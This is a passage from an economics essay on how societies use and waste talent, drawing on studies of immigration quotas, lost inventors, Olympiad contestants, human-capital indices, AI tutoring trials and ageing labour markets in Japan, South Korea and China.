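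More talent therefore lowered the private returns of the experts already there, as the scarcity argument predicts. The social value of the added talent is harder to judge, because a count of papers cannot grow much unless journals print more of them, and it gives little weight to a theorem that becomes useful in engineering twenty years later. The study is good evidence that mathematicians compete with one another, but weaker evidence that 300 more of them added almost nothing to the world.

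### The scientists whom the quotas kept out

By contrast, the American immigration quotas of the 1920s led to a loss of experts. A 1921 law limited yearly arrivals from each country to 3 percent of the people from that country counted in the 1910 U.S. census. A 1924 law cut this to 2 percent and used the 1890 census, taken before most southern and eastern Europeans had arrived. Immigration from Italy fell by more than 90 percent, while immigration from Britain and Ireland fell by only 19 percent.

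Congress meant the quotas to keep out unskilled workers and exempted professors and students, but many professors and students still stayed away. Moser, Parsa and San (2025), in *Immigration and Innovation*, used a directory of more than 82,000 scientists to work out when European-born scientists had arrived. Before the quotas, arrivals from eastern and southern Europe had been comparable to arrivals from the north and west. If that ratio had continued, the United States would have had another 1,164 scientists from the east and south by 1956. That is 38 a year, about the size of a major physics department, and more than half of them would have come as students. An earlier version of the paper, *Immigration, Science and Invention* (Moser and San 2019), reached almost the same total.

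To measure the effect on invention, Moser and colleagues used a computer program to group researchers into fields by similar keywords in their publications. They found 646 fields in the physical sciences. Scientists based in eastern and southern Europe had been publishing in 332 of these before 1924. They then compared American patents in those 332 fields with American patents in the rest.

Before the quotas, American scientists filed similar numbers of successful patents in both groups of fields. Between 1925 and 1954 they filed 847 a year in the fields with eastern and southern European research and 1,784 a year in the others. Both totals had grown several times over, but the first had grown much less. Averaged across fields, and allowing for differences between fields and years, the shortfall comes to 29 percent. In fields where most of the earlier researchers had been based in eastern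 and southern Europe, it was 51 percent. (The paper's conclusion gives "roughly two thirds" for all the exposed fields, which does not match these estimates.)

The most direct evidence on native inventors comes from scientists who were already in the United States before 1924. After the quotas, those in the affected fields patented 10.2 percent less than those in other fields, even though having fewer rivals for laboratories and university posts could have helped them. The gap widened to nearly 16 percent in the late 1930s, then narrowed. Because the comparison follows the same people over time, less able newcomers cannot explain the decline.

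Lost collaboration is the most likely reason. Americans who had worked with scientists from eastern and southern Europe, or with those scientists' collaborators, filed about a quarter fewer patents than expected after 1924. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who wrote papers with hundreds of people, is a later example. American authorities refused to let him back into the country in 1954. Until then, 60 percent of his new co-authors had been American, but over the next nine years only 24 percent were.

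The total damage is much less certain. Moser and colleagues calculate that American scientists filed 21,674 fewer patents between 1921 and 1950 because of the quotas, and that the 568 missing physical scientists would themselves have filed only about 6 percent of those patents. Each missing scientist would then have had to lead other people to file about 36 more, which is hard to believe. This suggests that some of these fields lost ground for other reasons.

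Canada had no such quotas, so it serves as a check. Canadian scientists' patents showed no general decline in the same fields, but the directory contains only about 2,600 scientists in Canada. Most of the fields must have had few or no Canadian patents, so a decline would be hard to detect. The estimate of about 10 percent for established scientists is therefore more credible than the total.

The world also lost less than the United States did, because some of the scientists went to Palestine, where they helped to build universities that later became centres of research. Fifteen scientists born in eastern and southern Europe arrived there in 1925. When scientists move elsewhere, other countries can still use their discoveries, but potential scientists who are never born or never trained make none.

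The quotas also cut the supply of ordinary labour. Davison, Doran and Yoon (2025) found that places and inventors with fewer low-skilled immigrants applied for fewer patents, especially in firms with large factories. They argue that many inventions of the time were profitable only when a firm employed many workers. California's tomato growers responded to a labour shortage by adopting an existing machine, but a shortage need not encourage new inventions. The quotas seem to have hurt other native workers too. *Immigration Restrictions and Natives’ Intergenerational Mobility* (Feigenbaum, Hung and colleagues, 2026) found that they made it harder for US-born white men to rise above their parents' position, because immigrant and native workers had complemented each other.

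### Rivals and collaborators

Experts compete for the same posts but also learn from one another, so the arrival of foreign experts can hurt or help those already there. It hurt American mathematicians, while American inventors were worse off when foreign experts stayed away. The net effect depends on how many posts there are and how closely people work together.

The Soviet émigré mathematicians arrived within a few years, many with established reputations, and looked for jobs in universities that were not expanding to receive them. Americans had hardly ever written papers with Soviet mathematicians before 1990, so the two groups met mainly as rivals. The scientists whom the quotas kept out, by contrast, would have come at a rate of 38 a year, during decades when patenting by American scientists grew several times over. About 400 of them would have worked in industry, where a useful discovery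 can fund another laboratory. More than half would have trained at American universities and formed working relationships there.

Other studies that Borjas and Doran describe support this distinction. When leading scientists left Nazi Germany, their doctoral students suffered, but their remaining colleagues did not become less productive. When outstanding scientists die, their coauthors publish much less. Much of the benefit of having such scientists around therefore seems to go to their close collaborators and students. Others in the same field may get little help from them and certainly face competition.

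The measures also differ, which makes the contrast look sharper than it is. A patent requires a new invention but does not compete for a fixed number of journal pages, so patent counts can grow when research improves. Paper counts mostly reflect who gets published.

A shrinking population would combine the harms of each episode. Universities would lose posts along with students, so the remaining mathematicians would face as much competition for each post as before and have fewer colleagues to learn from. If a country trained more of its unused talent without creating posts, it could repeat what happened in America in the 1990s, when newcomers displaced people who would have done similar work. The benefit of developing talent therefore depends partly on money for laboratories and salaries, and on whether the new researchers work on problems that others have neglected.

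### The missing machine

None of these episodes involved a machine that could do the thinking. The tomato harvester replaced manual workers, and the computers of the 1980s raised demand for graduates who could use them. When young graduates became scarce, employers had to bid for them because the alternatives were older graduates or people without degrees. A program that could do a young graduate's work would let those employers use it instead of bidding for scarce workers, as tomato growers could with the harvester in 1965.

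For researchers, such a program would resemble the Soviet influx in some ways and the missing immigrants in others. It would not need a professor's salary, but its theorems would still compete for readers, as Soviet papers did even in countries where few émigrés settled. It could also supply ideas that people build on, as a good colleague does. The five episodes show both effects among human experts, but they cannot show how long a human partner would remain useful to the program.

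## Measurements of unused talent and the cost of developing it

The study of America's immigration quotas estimated how many scientists never arrived by assuming that earlier patterns of arrival would have continued. Measuring unused talent also requires an assumption about what would have happened. Nobody can observe the patent that a child would have filed with better schooling, so researchers compare the later outcomes of people who seem to have been equally able at some earlier point. The difference in outcomes measures lost talent only if those people really were equally able.

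### Children who did not become inventors

*Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) linked the records of 1.2 million American inventors to tax returns, which identified many of their parents. About 8 in every 1,000 children from the richest 1 percent of families became inventors, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 from families with below-median incomes.

To separate ability from opportunity, the team used mathematics tests that New York City gives its pupils from about the age of eight. Children with top scores were much more likely to become inventors, but mainly if their parents were well off. Scores at that age explained less than a third of the gap between rich and poor children in becoming inventors. Scores at about fourteen explained roughly half, because poorer pupils had fallen behind since the earlier tests. Some of the apparent difference in ability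 at fourteen is therefore talent already wasted, and a study that starts with older children will find a smaller loss.

Bell and colleagues think that many of these "lost Einsteins" never met an inventor. Children who grew up near inventors in a particular technology were more likely to invent in that same technology, and girls were more likely to do so if the local inventors included women. Money or general ability could hardly explain such a specific pattern. They also found that inventors from poor families produced patents of about average influence. If high barriers had kept out all but the most gifted, these patents should have been more influential than average, whereas a lack of exposure keeps out people regardless of how gifted they are.

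"Who Becomes an Inventor in America?" calculates that the country would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from outside the richest fifth of families invented at the same rate as white men from that fifth. This is best read as an upper limit because the calculation counts the whole gap in invention rates as the result of barriers, although early test scores explain part of it and some people would prefer other work.

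### Equal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, teenagers from over a hundred countries take the same test. Each country enters up to six pupils, who attempt six problems worth seven points each. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced the 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 and counted their doctorates, publications and citations in mathematics up to 2015.

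Even within this small elite, each extra point scored was associated with 2.6 percent more publications and 4.3 percent more citations. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely as people with doctorates from the ten leading departments to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

Contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics than contestants from rich countries with the same score. Agarwal and Gaule report that these contestants also produced 34 percent fewer publications and received 56 percent fewer citations. Those figures are differences in logarithms, which exaggerate large gaps, so the ordinary percentages are closer to 29 and 43. The shortfall was smaller for contestants from middle-income countries. If contestants from all the poorer countries had matched those from rich ones, all contestants together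 would have produced about 10 percent more publications and received 17 percent more citations.

Pupils in poor countries may train harder for the contest and so have less natural talent than pupils in rich countries with the same score, though Agarwal and Gaule point out that rich countries have better training camps. Some pupils may also use a medal to get into a university and then choose a career that pays more. An online search for 2,272 medallists found no sign that those from poorer countries were more likely to have moved into other academic fields or prominent jobs in industry. Such a search misses people with good jobs and no online profile, so some of the talent lost to mathematics may have gone into other occupations.

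The larger loss probably happens before the contest. Rich countries have about 15 percent of the world's people but won 64 percent of the gold medals. Agarwal and Gaule (2025), in *The Talent Equation*, count three gold medallists from Africa and 86 from Romania. Medals are a poor measure of how many able teenagers a country has, because India can enter only as many contestants as Luxembourg. But India rose from 52nd place in 2017 to fourth in 2024, probably because selection and training improved, since its people's natural ability could not have changed that fast.

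### Opening the professions

White men made up 94 percent of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62 percent in 2010. In *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth*, Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues (2019) estimated how much this change and similar ones in other occupations had added to output. They had no test scores, so they assumed that women and Black men are born with the same range of talents as white men. Under that assumption, if far fewer women than men practise law, employers must pay women less than they produce, training must cost them more, or social norms must steer them elsewhere.

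Hsieh and colleagues inferred these barriers mainly from the number of people in each occupation, because pay alone does not reveal them. When only the most gifted women get into a profession, their ability offsets some of the effect of discrimination on their pay. In 1980 young white women were a quarter as likely as young white men to be lawyers and 64 times as likely to be secretaries, yet the pay gap was almost the same in both jobs. For white women in law and medicine in 1960, the barriers were as severe as if employers had paid them a tenth of what they produced.

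The fall in these barriers accounts for about 41 percent of the growth in market output per person between 1960 and 2010. Better access to education and training contributed far more than the decline in discrimination at work. Most of the gain came from white women, because they far outnumbered Black workers. Part of it came from women moving from unpaid work at home to paid work. When Hsieh and colleagues also count the value of housework, the fall in barriers accounts for 33 percent of growth.

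The estimate also depends on why people choose their jobs. If everybody were equally good at every job and chose by taste alone, falling barriers would explain only 6 percent of growth, or 20 percent together with changing social norms. Wage data suggest that about a fifth of people choose this way, which gives an estimate of 37 percent. None of these figures includes inventions by the newcomers, because the calculation takes technology as given.

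The United States cannot repeat this gain, though removing every barrier that remained in 2010 would have raised its output by another 9.9 percent. Countries where few women have paid jobs have more left to gain.

### Whole countries

The World Bank's *The Human Capital Index+ 2026* (2026) scores countries by how productive a child born there today can expect to become. The index (HCI+) gives up to 50 points for health, 188 for education and 87 for what people learn at work, so the maximum is 325. A year of school is worth 12 points if pupils learn as much as those in the best systems. If pupils score 400 on tests, against a benchmark of 625, ten years of school count as 6.4 years.

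Each point represents about 1 percent of lifetime earnings. Because percentages compound, a country's score S needs converting before anyone can compare levels of productivity:

H = exp((S − 325) ÷ 100)

Here exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets, and H is productivity as a share of the full benchmark. India scores 39 for health, 97 for education and 23 for work, a total of 159. The power is (159 − 325) ÷ 100 = −1.66, so H is 0.19, which means a child born in India can expect to develop about a fifth of the benchmark productivity. The United States scores 252, which gives an H of 0.48, and Japan scores 284, which gives 0.66. India has more than four times as many people as the United States, but its human capital, measured as population times H, is only about 1.7 times as large.

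Money explains only part of the differences. Viet Nam scores 82 points more than South Africa at a similar income, which makes its children's expected productivity more than twice as high. If every country matched the better performers at its own income level, the average child would earn 47 percent more. (The cover of the World Bank's brief describes this as the share of potential earnings that children forgo, but that share is 32 percent.)

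The index also shows where talent that countries have already paid to develop goes unused. Women score higher than men worldwide for health and education but much lower for work. Equal scores would raise women's future earnings by 56 percent in South Asia. This comparison uses a narrow definition of skill, since the World Bank assumes people lose 1.25 percent of their productivity for every year outside employment, including years spent bringing up children.

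Shin extends the HCI+ to allow for how well placed a country is to use AI. The resulting measure, the Effective Cognitive Population (ECP), is:

ECP = N × H × (1 + A × C)

N is the population. A combines a country's digital infrastructure with its capacity for innovation, and C measures its regulation and ethics, all on scales from 0 to 1 that Shin takes from an International Monetary Fund index. If A is 0.6 and C is 0.7, the last bracket is 1.42, so the country's people count for 42 percent more. Because the formula multiplies A by C, good digital infrastructure adds little where regulation is weak.

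Across 144 countries, headcount alone explains 62 percent of the variation in total output. Weighting headcount by the HCI+ raises this to 85 percent, and adding the AI term raises it only to 88 percent. Rich countries tend to score well on the AI term anyway. Shin also found no evidence that digital opportunity and regulation reinforce each other, as the formula assumes. The AI term's upper limit of a doubling is a convention, not an estimate of AI's effect on productivity.

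The ECP compares countries in a single year, so Shin warns against treating it as a forecast about population decline or citing it as evidence that falling fertility is harmless. The formula also counts AI as something that makes people more capable, so it would be a poor guide wherever AI replaced them.

### Malnutrition and lead

Some ability is lost before a child reaches school. About 150 million children under five are stunted, or very short for their age, usually because of poor nutrition and repeated infections. The World Bank assumes that stunting reduces adult height by 10.2 centimetres and that each lost centimetre is associated with 3.4 percent lower earnings, which together imply about 29 percent lower productivity. The HCI+ gives this effect half its weight because poor survival rates partly reflect the same ill health. On that basis, ending stunting would raise the world's average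 human capital by about 4 percent.

Height is only a marker of early health, so the link to earnings might have other causes. A trial in Guatemala that began in 1969 provides more direct evidence. John Hoddinott and colleagues (2008) found that men who received a nutritious drink before age three earned 46 percent more per hour as adults, although women's wages did not clearly rise. The trial covered only four villages, so the true effect could be much smaller.

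Lead harms the developing brain, and children still swallow it in paint dust, spices and food cooked in contaminated pots. Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana (2023) estimate that the average child in low- and middle-income countries loses 5.9 IQ points to lead in the first five years of life. A loss like this reduces the number of very high scorers by the largest proportion. If IQ follows its usual bell curve, 23 people in every 1,000 score at least 130. If everyone lost 5.9 points, only about 8 would, and the group from which researchers are usually recruited would shrink by almost two thirds.

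The estimate is uncertain because many countries rarely test children's blood for lead, and the estimated effect on IQ comes from studies that followed children over time rather than from experiments. But the remedy can be very cheap. Jenna Forsyth and colleagues (2023) found lead in 47 percent of turmeric samples from Bangladeshi markets in 2019. After the government fined sellers and publicised the danger, the researchers found none in 2021.

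### How much population decline this could offset

In the simplest case, a population halves while the share of its able people who go into research doubles, so the number of researchers stays the same. One in five of 10 million able people is 2 million researchers, and so is two in five of 5 million.

That result assumes that the additional researchers are as productive as the others. If they were 70 percent as productive, total research would fall by 15 percent. With a larger share of able people in research, the number outside it would also drop from 8 million to 3 million, a steeper fall than the population's, so hospitals, schools and companies would have fewer of them for each person they serve. The doubling would do much less harm to other work if the new researchers came from unemployment or from jobs that make little use of their ability.

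The same conversion works for the other estimates. A 47 percent gain offsets a 32 percent population decline, because 1.47 × 0.68 is about 1.

| Change | Gain | Population decline offset | Years of 1 percent decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining barriers to American women and Black men disappear | 10% of output | 9% | 9 |
| Olympiad contestants from poorer countries publish as much as those from rich ones | 10% of their publications | 9% | 9 |
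| Every country matches the better performers at its income level | 47% of earnings | 32% | 38 |
| The share of able people in research doubles | 100% of researchers | 50% | 69 |
| All American children invent as often as white boys from rich families | 300% of inventors | 75% | 138 |

The rows measure different things and sometimes count the same people, so they can't be added up. Even the smaller gains would matter in this century, because the United Nations expects the world's population to shrink by much less than 1 percent a year at first. But each gain happens only once, while a population with low fertility keeps shrinking. Better use of talent can therefore delay a fall in cognitive capacity by decades, and perhaps by more than a century, but not prevent it.

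### Finding the right people

Testing every child is a fairly cheap way to find some of the gifted children whom teachers and parents overlook. After a large Florida school district began to screen all its seven-year-olds for gifted classes instead of waiting for adults to nominate them, the proportion of disadvantaged children in these classes nearly tripled (Card and Giuliano 2016).

It is less clear whether early scores identify the best adults. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed the careers of leading scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players and found that outstanding children and outstanding adults were mostly different people. Fortune (2026) quotes their figure for chess, where the world's ten best juniors and ten best adults are "nearly 90% different individuals". World-class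 adults had typically practised several disciplines when young and improved more gradually than those who ended up just below. RPTU, Güllich's university, concludes in *Is talented youth nurtured the wrong way?* that programmes for gifted children have rested on false premises.

The figures do not fully support that conclusion. Many thousands of children play competitive chess, so if even one in ten of the best juniors later joins the world's top ten adults, early success greatly improves the odds. Comparing only people who got near the top can also mislead, because anyone who got there without early promise must have had some other advantage. The Olympiad results are evidence against the conclusion, and half of all Fields medallists had competed there. It seems sensible to support teenagers with high scores without giving up on ten-year-olds with low ones. Programmes that admit people at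 several ages would probably waste less talent than those that select once.

### What it costs to train them

There is little evidence on which programmes work. Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues (2014) compared applicants who had just passed or just missed the entrance mark for selective public schools in Boston and New York, and found that admission barely improved their later test scores. In Florida, Card and Giuliano found that separate classes for high achievers raised Black and Hispanic pupils' scores by half a standard deviation, enough to move an average pupil ahead of about 69 percent of others. Neither study tracked whether the pupils became researchers. Agarwal and Gaule, who founded a fund for Olympiad medallists, acknowledge that nobody knows whether special schools, distance learning or short intensive courses do most for a later career.

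A rough calculation shows how much this ignorance matters. If a four-year scholarship costs $200,000 and closes the whole 16-point gap in doctorates between contestants from poor and rich countries, 100 scholarships would produce 16 extra mathematicians at $1.25 million each. On the lower of the two estimates from Jones's equations, a year of research adds a little over one average income, or about $17,000, to world output, and the benefit then fades by 2 percent a year. At a discount rate of 3 percent, that year's work is worth about $340,000. After subtracting $150,000 a year for salary and other costs, and allowing for eight years of study first, each extra mathematician would repay the $1.25 million in about ten years of research.

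If the scholarships closed only a quarter of the gap, each extra mathematician would cost $5 million. On the lower estimate of what research is worth, a forty-year career would not repay that, but on the higher estimate it would be repaid within five years. On either estimate, the investment fails if the compute needed to do the same research costs less than the $150,000 a year that the mathematician costs.

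Training also takes a long time, and some Olympiad contestants finish their doctorates more than a decade after the contest. Helping people migrate once they are trained can bring results sooner. Ruchir Agarwal, Ina Ganguli and colleagues (2023) found that medallists who migrated to the United States produced much more research than equally talented ones elsewhere. They estimate that removing the financial obstacles to such moves could increase the scientific output of future generations by 42 percent. The true gain is probably smaller, because those who migrate may be more ambitious to begin with, and newcomers can displace others when universities have a fixed number of posts, as happened with the Soviet mathematicians. But a visa costs a government very little, and the obstacles to granting more are largely political.

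### AI tutoring

Individual teaching is effective but expensive, and AI could make it cheap. Owen Henkel and colleagues (2024) studied pupils in eleven Ghanaian schools who used an AI mathematics tutor on a phone for an hour a week. After eight months, these pupils had gained about 0.37 standard deviations more than other pupils, at an extra cost of roughly $5 each. In Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) ran a six-week randomised trial of after-school sessions with a chatbot and a teacher. The pupils scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the control group on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. Part of the test covered the tool itself, so the gain in ordinary school subjects was probably smaller.

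Access to a chatbot does not ensure that pupils learn. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave Turkish secondary school pupils a standard chatbot for mathematics practice. These pupils solved 48 percent more of the practice problems than pupils without one, but did 17 percent worse in an exam taken without help, apparently because they had copied answers. A version that gave hints prevented most of this harm but did not raise exam results. These trials used systems that are now well out of date. Newer ones can explain much harder material, but pupils can copy from them just as easily.

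Cheaper lessons would help most where good teachers are scarce, provided that pupils have electricity, a device and enough to eat. They would do less for an Olympiad medallist who needs a visa, a doctoral place and a salary. An AI tutor might partly make up for a lack of exposure to inventors by describing what they do, but Bell and colleagues' results suggest that children also need to meet inventors who resemble them. Agarwal and Gaule think AI could help spot promising pupils from their written work, but they find no solid evidence yet that it does so reliably or without favouring pupils from wealthy families.

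Progress in AI also changes the value of the training. If an AI tutor cut the cost of an extra mathematician from $1.25 million to $600,000, many more scholarships would be worthwhile, provided research kept its current value. But a system that can teach mathematics up to research level may also be able to do much of the research, and the value of the mathematician's work could then fall faster than the cost of the training.

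## Evidence from countries that are already ageing or shrinking

Some countries already have far fewer young workers than they once did. *How an Economy Shrinks in Space* (Ogawa and Mori, 2026) reports that Japan's population aged 15 to 64 peaked in 1995 and has since fallen by about 17 percent. South Korea's peaked in 2018. If scarcity makes people more valuable, employers there should be paying more, and people whose ability used to go to waste should be finding better work, although employers can also respond to the scarcity by buying machines.

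### Robots in place of middle-aged workers

In 2014 American industry had 8.4 robots per thousand workers, while Germany had 17.1 and South Korea 19.7. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, tested whether ageing explains such differences. They measured ageing by the ratio of people over 55 to people aged 21 to 55. Between 1990 and 2025 this ratio was due to rise by 51 percentage points in Germany and by 28 in the United States.

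Simply comparing ageing and robot use across countries could mislead. Ageing may affect the use of technology, but technology may also affect a country's age structure, because workers migrate to countries with good jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984, which later robot use could hardly have affected. The estimated effect of ageing became slightly larger. They also found that ageing before 1990 did not predict later robot use, which makes it less likely that some lasting national trait leads to both low birth rates and greater use of robots.

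Across 60 countries, ageing alone accounts for about 35 percent of the variation in how quickly industry adopted robots between 1993 and 2014. A rise of 10 percentage points in the ratio of older to middle-aged workers was associated with about 1.6 extra robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of about 3. If the United States had aged as fast as Germany, the gap in robot adoption between them would have been about half as large. These estimates exclude Japan because the definition used in its robot statistics changed in 2000.

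The labour shortage behind these figures is in manual work. In the United States, the proportion of workers in production jobs drops sharply after about age 50, while older people continue to work in offices and services. An ageing country therefore runs short of factory workers first. Acemoglu told MIT News that some countries invest in robots because they lack "middle-aged labor that would be necessary for blue-collar work". The study's findings on other technologies support this explanation. Ageing countries imported more automatic welding machines and computer-controlled machine tools, but not more computers or hand-operated tools.

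Acemoglu and Restrepo found that population size made no difference to automation once they accounted for age structure. This agrees with the wage formula, in which only relative scarcity matters, and it means that employers in a country that shrank without ageing would have no special reason to automate.

When production workers become scarce and expensive, firms buy more of the machines that replace them, as California's tomato growers did after the Bracero programme ended. Inventors also have more reason to design such machines, and automation accounts for a larger share of patents in ageing countries. Ageing nevertheless raised the relative pay of manufacturing workers, and in the study's model their pay stays higher even after firms have automated. However, labour's share of income fell in ageing countries, most clearly in the industries best suited to robots.

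Robots also spread to countries without a shortage of workers. Germany and Japan export them, and a factory in a younger country may buy them because they have become good and cheap. Wages can then fall even where workers were never scarce, as is possible in the model.

The robot study provides no direct evidence that a shortage of programmers would lead to programs that write code, because ageing had not made office workers scarce. A shortage would create the same incentive to automate intellectual work, but such automation can begin without one. Employers already spend so much on programmers and accountants that a cheaper substitute would be profitable even if the number of these workers were growing.

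### Growth with fewer workers

*The Effect of Population Aging on Economic Growth* (Maestas, Mullen and Powell, 2023) found that ageing slowed growth in American states between 1980 and 2010, which implies that machines did not fully replace the missing workers. Because young people leave states whose economies are failing, slow growth can also cause ageing. The study therefore used only the ageing that could be predicted from each state's earlier age structure. For example, a state with many residents in their fifties in 1980 was bound to have many in their sixties in 1990, whatever happened to its economy.

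When the share of adults aged 60 and over rose by a tenth, for example from 24 to 26.4 percent, output per person was 5.5 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. A third of the loss came from having fewer people in work, and the rest came from a 3.4 percent fall in output per hour. Hourly compensation fell by almost exactly as much as output per hour.

These results weaken the claim that the remaining workers will earn a premium. In the ageing states, wages fell by 3.4 percent for workers over 60 and by 2.9 percent for those aged 40 to 59. For workers under 40, wages fell by an estimated 1.7 percent, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Younger workers may have gained relative to older ones, as scarcity would predict, but there is no sign that their pay rose. Maestas and colleagues suggest that this is because younger workers lost the help of experienced colleagues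 who retired, or because fewer new firms were started in ageing states.

Robots are only a partial answer to this, because most Americans work outside the industries that use them. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that, over twelve years, a 10-point rise in their ageing ratio increased output per worker by 16 percent more in the industries easiest to automate than in the hardest. Across all industries, the average effect was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The comparison of states leaves out anything that affected the whole country equally, such as a change in federal pensions or interest rates.

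Kenny, in *Can we sustain progress and convergence in an ageing world?*, reports that income per person in rich countries grew by 2 percent a year when their working-age populations were growing, but by only 0.9 percent when they were shrinking. Part of that gap is arithmetic, because output per person falls when a smaller share of the population is of working age, even if every worker produces as much as before. In Japan, this effect lowered growth by about 0.6 percentage points a year, more than half the gap that Kenny reports. Other problems, such as the European debt crisis, also happened to occur while workforces were shrinking.

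*The Wealth of Working Nations* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao, 2023) divides output by the number of people aged 15 to 64, which removes the arithmetic effect of having fewer people of working age. The table shows average yearly percentage changes between 1991 and 2019.

| | Japan | United States | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 0.83 | 2.58 | 0.70 |
| Working-age adults | −0.54 | 0.91 | −0.08 |
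| Output per working-age adult | 1.39 | 1.65 | 0.79 |
| Jobs per working-age adult | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Hours per worker | −0.61 | −0.04 | −0.26 |
| Output per hour worked | 1.26 | 1.53 | 0.71 |

Japan's total output grew a third as fast as America's, but its output per working-age adult grew almost as fast. From 1998 to 2019, output per working-age adult grew slightly faster in Japan, by a cumulative 31.9 percent against 29.5 percent in America. Italy did much worse, although its working-age population barely shrank. Whether a country stagnates evidently depends on more than whether its workforce is shrinking.

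The measure somewhat overstates Japan's performance. About a quarter of Japanese people over 64 work or look for work, and the measure includes the output of those who work but does not count them as working-age. If working age is extended to 69, Japan's growth rate falls to 1.21 percent and America's to 1.58 percent. Output per worker grew by 0.65 percent a year in Japan, compared with 1.49 percent in the United States, partly because many of the new Japanese workers had part-time jobs.

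Those new workers also explain much of Japan's success. Compounded over 28 years, the figures in the table imply that the number of working-age adults fell by about 14 percent while the number of people with jobs rose by about 6 percent. The extra workers were mainly women and people from the growing older population. Japan is the clearest case of a country using neglected talent to make up for a shrinking population, at least in the number of people employed, although total hours worked still fell by about 11 percent.

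### Japan: higher pay for whom

The same reserve of workers helps explain why the long decline did not raise Japanese workers' pay. According to the OECD, average pay after inflation was roughly the same around 2020 as in the early 1990s. Employers who could hire married women part-time, or keep retired men on at lower salaries, did not have to offer higher pay to attract young full-time staff.

That has begun to change as the reserve runs down. Rengo, Japan's main trade union federation, won average rises of 5.1 percent in 2024 and 5.25 percent in 2025, the largest since 1991. But prices rose faster than pay, so average real wages fell in every year from 2022 to 2025, according to the labour ministry's monthly survey. A weak yen and expensive imports caused much of that inflation, so the severe labour shortage may still have pushed wages up, though not by enough to protect workers' standard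 of living.

The shortages are mostly in manual and personal work. In 2024 Japan's public employment offices had more than five openings for every person seeking construction work, but fewer than one for every two people seeking office work. Starting pay rose that year by about 5.7 percent for high school graduates and 4.6 percent for university graduates. One year is weak evidence, but the longer record is similar. Daiji Kawaguchi and Yuko Mori (2016) found that the pay gap between university and high school graduates widened in the United States between 1986 and 2008 but not in Japan, largely because the supply of university graduates grew faster in Japan.

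Specialists can also lose their market when the people around them leave. Ogawa and Mori show that each industry needs a minimum local population. In Japan, a bakery or a physician's practice can survive in a city of about 30,000 people, a law office needs about 50,000, and television production needs a million. As a small city shrinks, it drops below several of these thresholds at once. Every industry in Japan in 2009 still existed there in 2021, but many had disappeared from the smaller cities.

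A scarcity of lawyers in such a city does not make each one more valuable, because the clients have gone too. A lawyer there must move or take work that uses less of their legal training. In cities of 10,000 to 30,000 people, 26 percent of the industries that disappeared left no related industry behind, compared with 1 percent in cities of over a million. Young workers respond by moving to Tokyo, where the yearly net gain of people in their twenties rose from about 62,000 in 2010 to more than 110,000 by 2023–25.

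Ogawa and Mori find that young people who leave declining cities gain the most pay if they come from the largest of these cities or from the smallest and fastest-declining ones, where they have the most to lose by staying. Part of the gain is pay that they would have lost to decline at home. The study cannot fully separate the effects of population decline from those of earlier local shocks, such as factory closures, but it shows that a good deal of skill can be wasted without showing up in national figures.

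### South Korea: many degrees and a modest premium

South Korea has one of the world's lowest fertility rates and one of its most educated populations. About 70 percent of Koreans aged 25 to 34 have a degree or other higher qualification, the largest share in the OECD. Yet the OECD's *Education at a Glance* reports suggest that Koreans with higher education earn only about a third more than those who stopped after secondary school, compared with an average of more than 50 percent more across member countries.

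The reason is that a falling number of young people need not mean a falling number of graduates. About a million Koreans were born each year in the mid-1960s, and roughly three in ten of them went on to higher education. In the mid-1990s there were about 700,000 births a year, and seven in ten of those children did. For every 100 people in the older group who retire, the younger group therefore supplies about 70 replacements:

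- 49 graduates take the place of 30
- 21 people without higher education take the place of 70

The country loses almost a third of its workers in this exchange but still gains graduates. Workers become scarce in the jobs that graduates try to avoid. The robot data fit this pattern, because the rich countries where schooling rose fastest also tended to adopt more robots. Dae-Il Kim and Robert Topel (1995) found the same effect of supply on pay much earlier, when Korean wage differences between education levels narrowed as the number of educated workers grew.

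Pay also varies widely by employer. According to Statistics Korea, employees of large companies earned an average of 5.93 million won a month in 2023, about twice as much as those in small and medium-sized ones. Families therefore have good reason to compete for places at the universities that lead to the best employers, even if the average degree pays modestly. Many graduates do not get jobs with those employers. In the OECD's latest Survey of Adult Skills, about 31 percent of Korean workers had higher qualifications than their jobs required, compared with 23 percent across the OECD.

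South Korea's low premium is therefore poor evidence about a real shortage of graduates, which has not happened yet. Only about 230,000 Koreans were born in 2023. If seven in ten of them complete higher education, they will supply around 160,000 graduates in the mid-2040s, when more than 400,000 graduates born in the mid-1980s will be nearing retirement. The numbers of trained people and customers will then both fall steeply. Kenny cites a projection by the economist Michael Clemens in which the shrinking workforce cuts the growth of Korean income per person by 1 percentage point a year over the next half century. Raising migrants from 3 to 15 percent of the workforce over forty years would offset most of the loss.

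### China: graduates without suitable work

China shows how a country can run short of workers and of graduate jobs at the same time. Its population aged 16 to 59 fell by nearly 7 million in 2024, according to official figures. In 2025 its colleges and universities produced about 12.2 million graduates, more than ten times as many as in 2001. That August the official unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24 who were not studying reached 18.9 percent.

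The people leaving China's workforce are mostly farmers, builders and factory workers who grew up when very few people went to university. Few of the jobs they leave are ones that graduates have trained for. In a plan published in the mid-2010s, three Chinese ministries expected ten manufacturing industries to be short of almost 30 million skilled workers by 2025. An accounting graduate would need retraining to work as a welder, and may not want the job after sixteen years of education.

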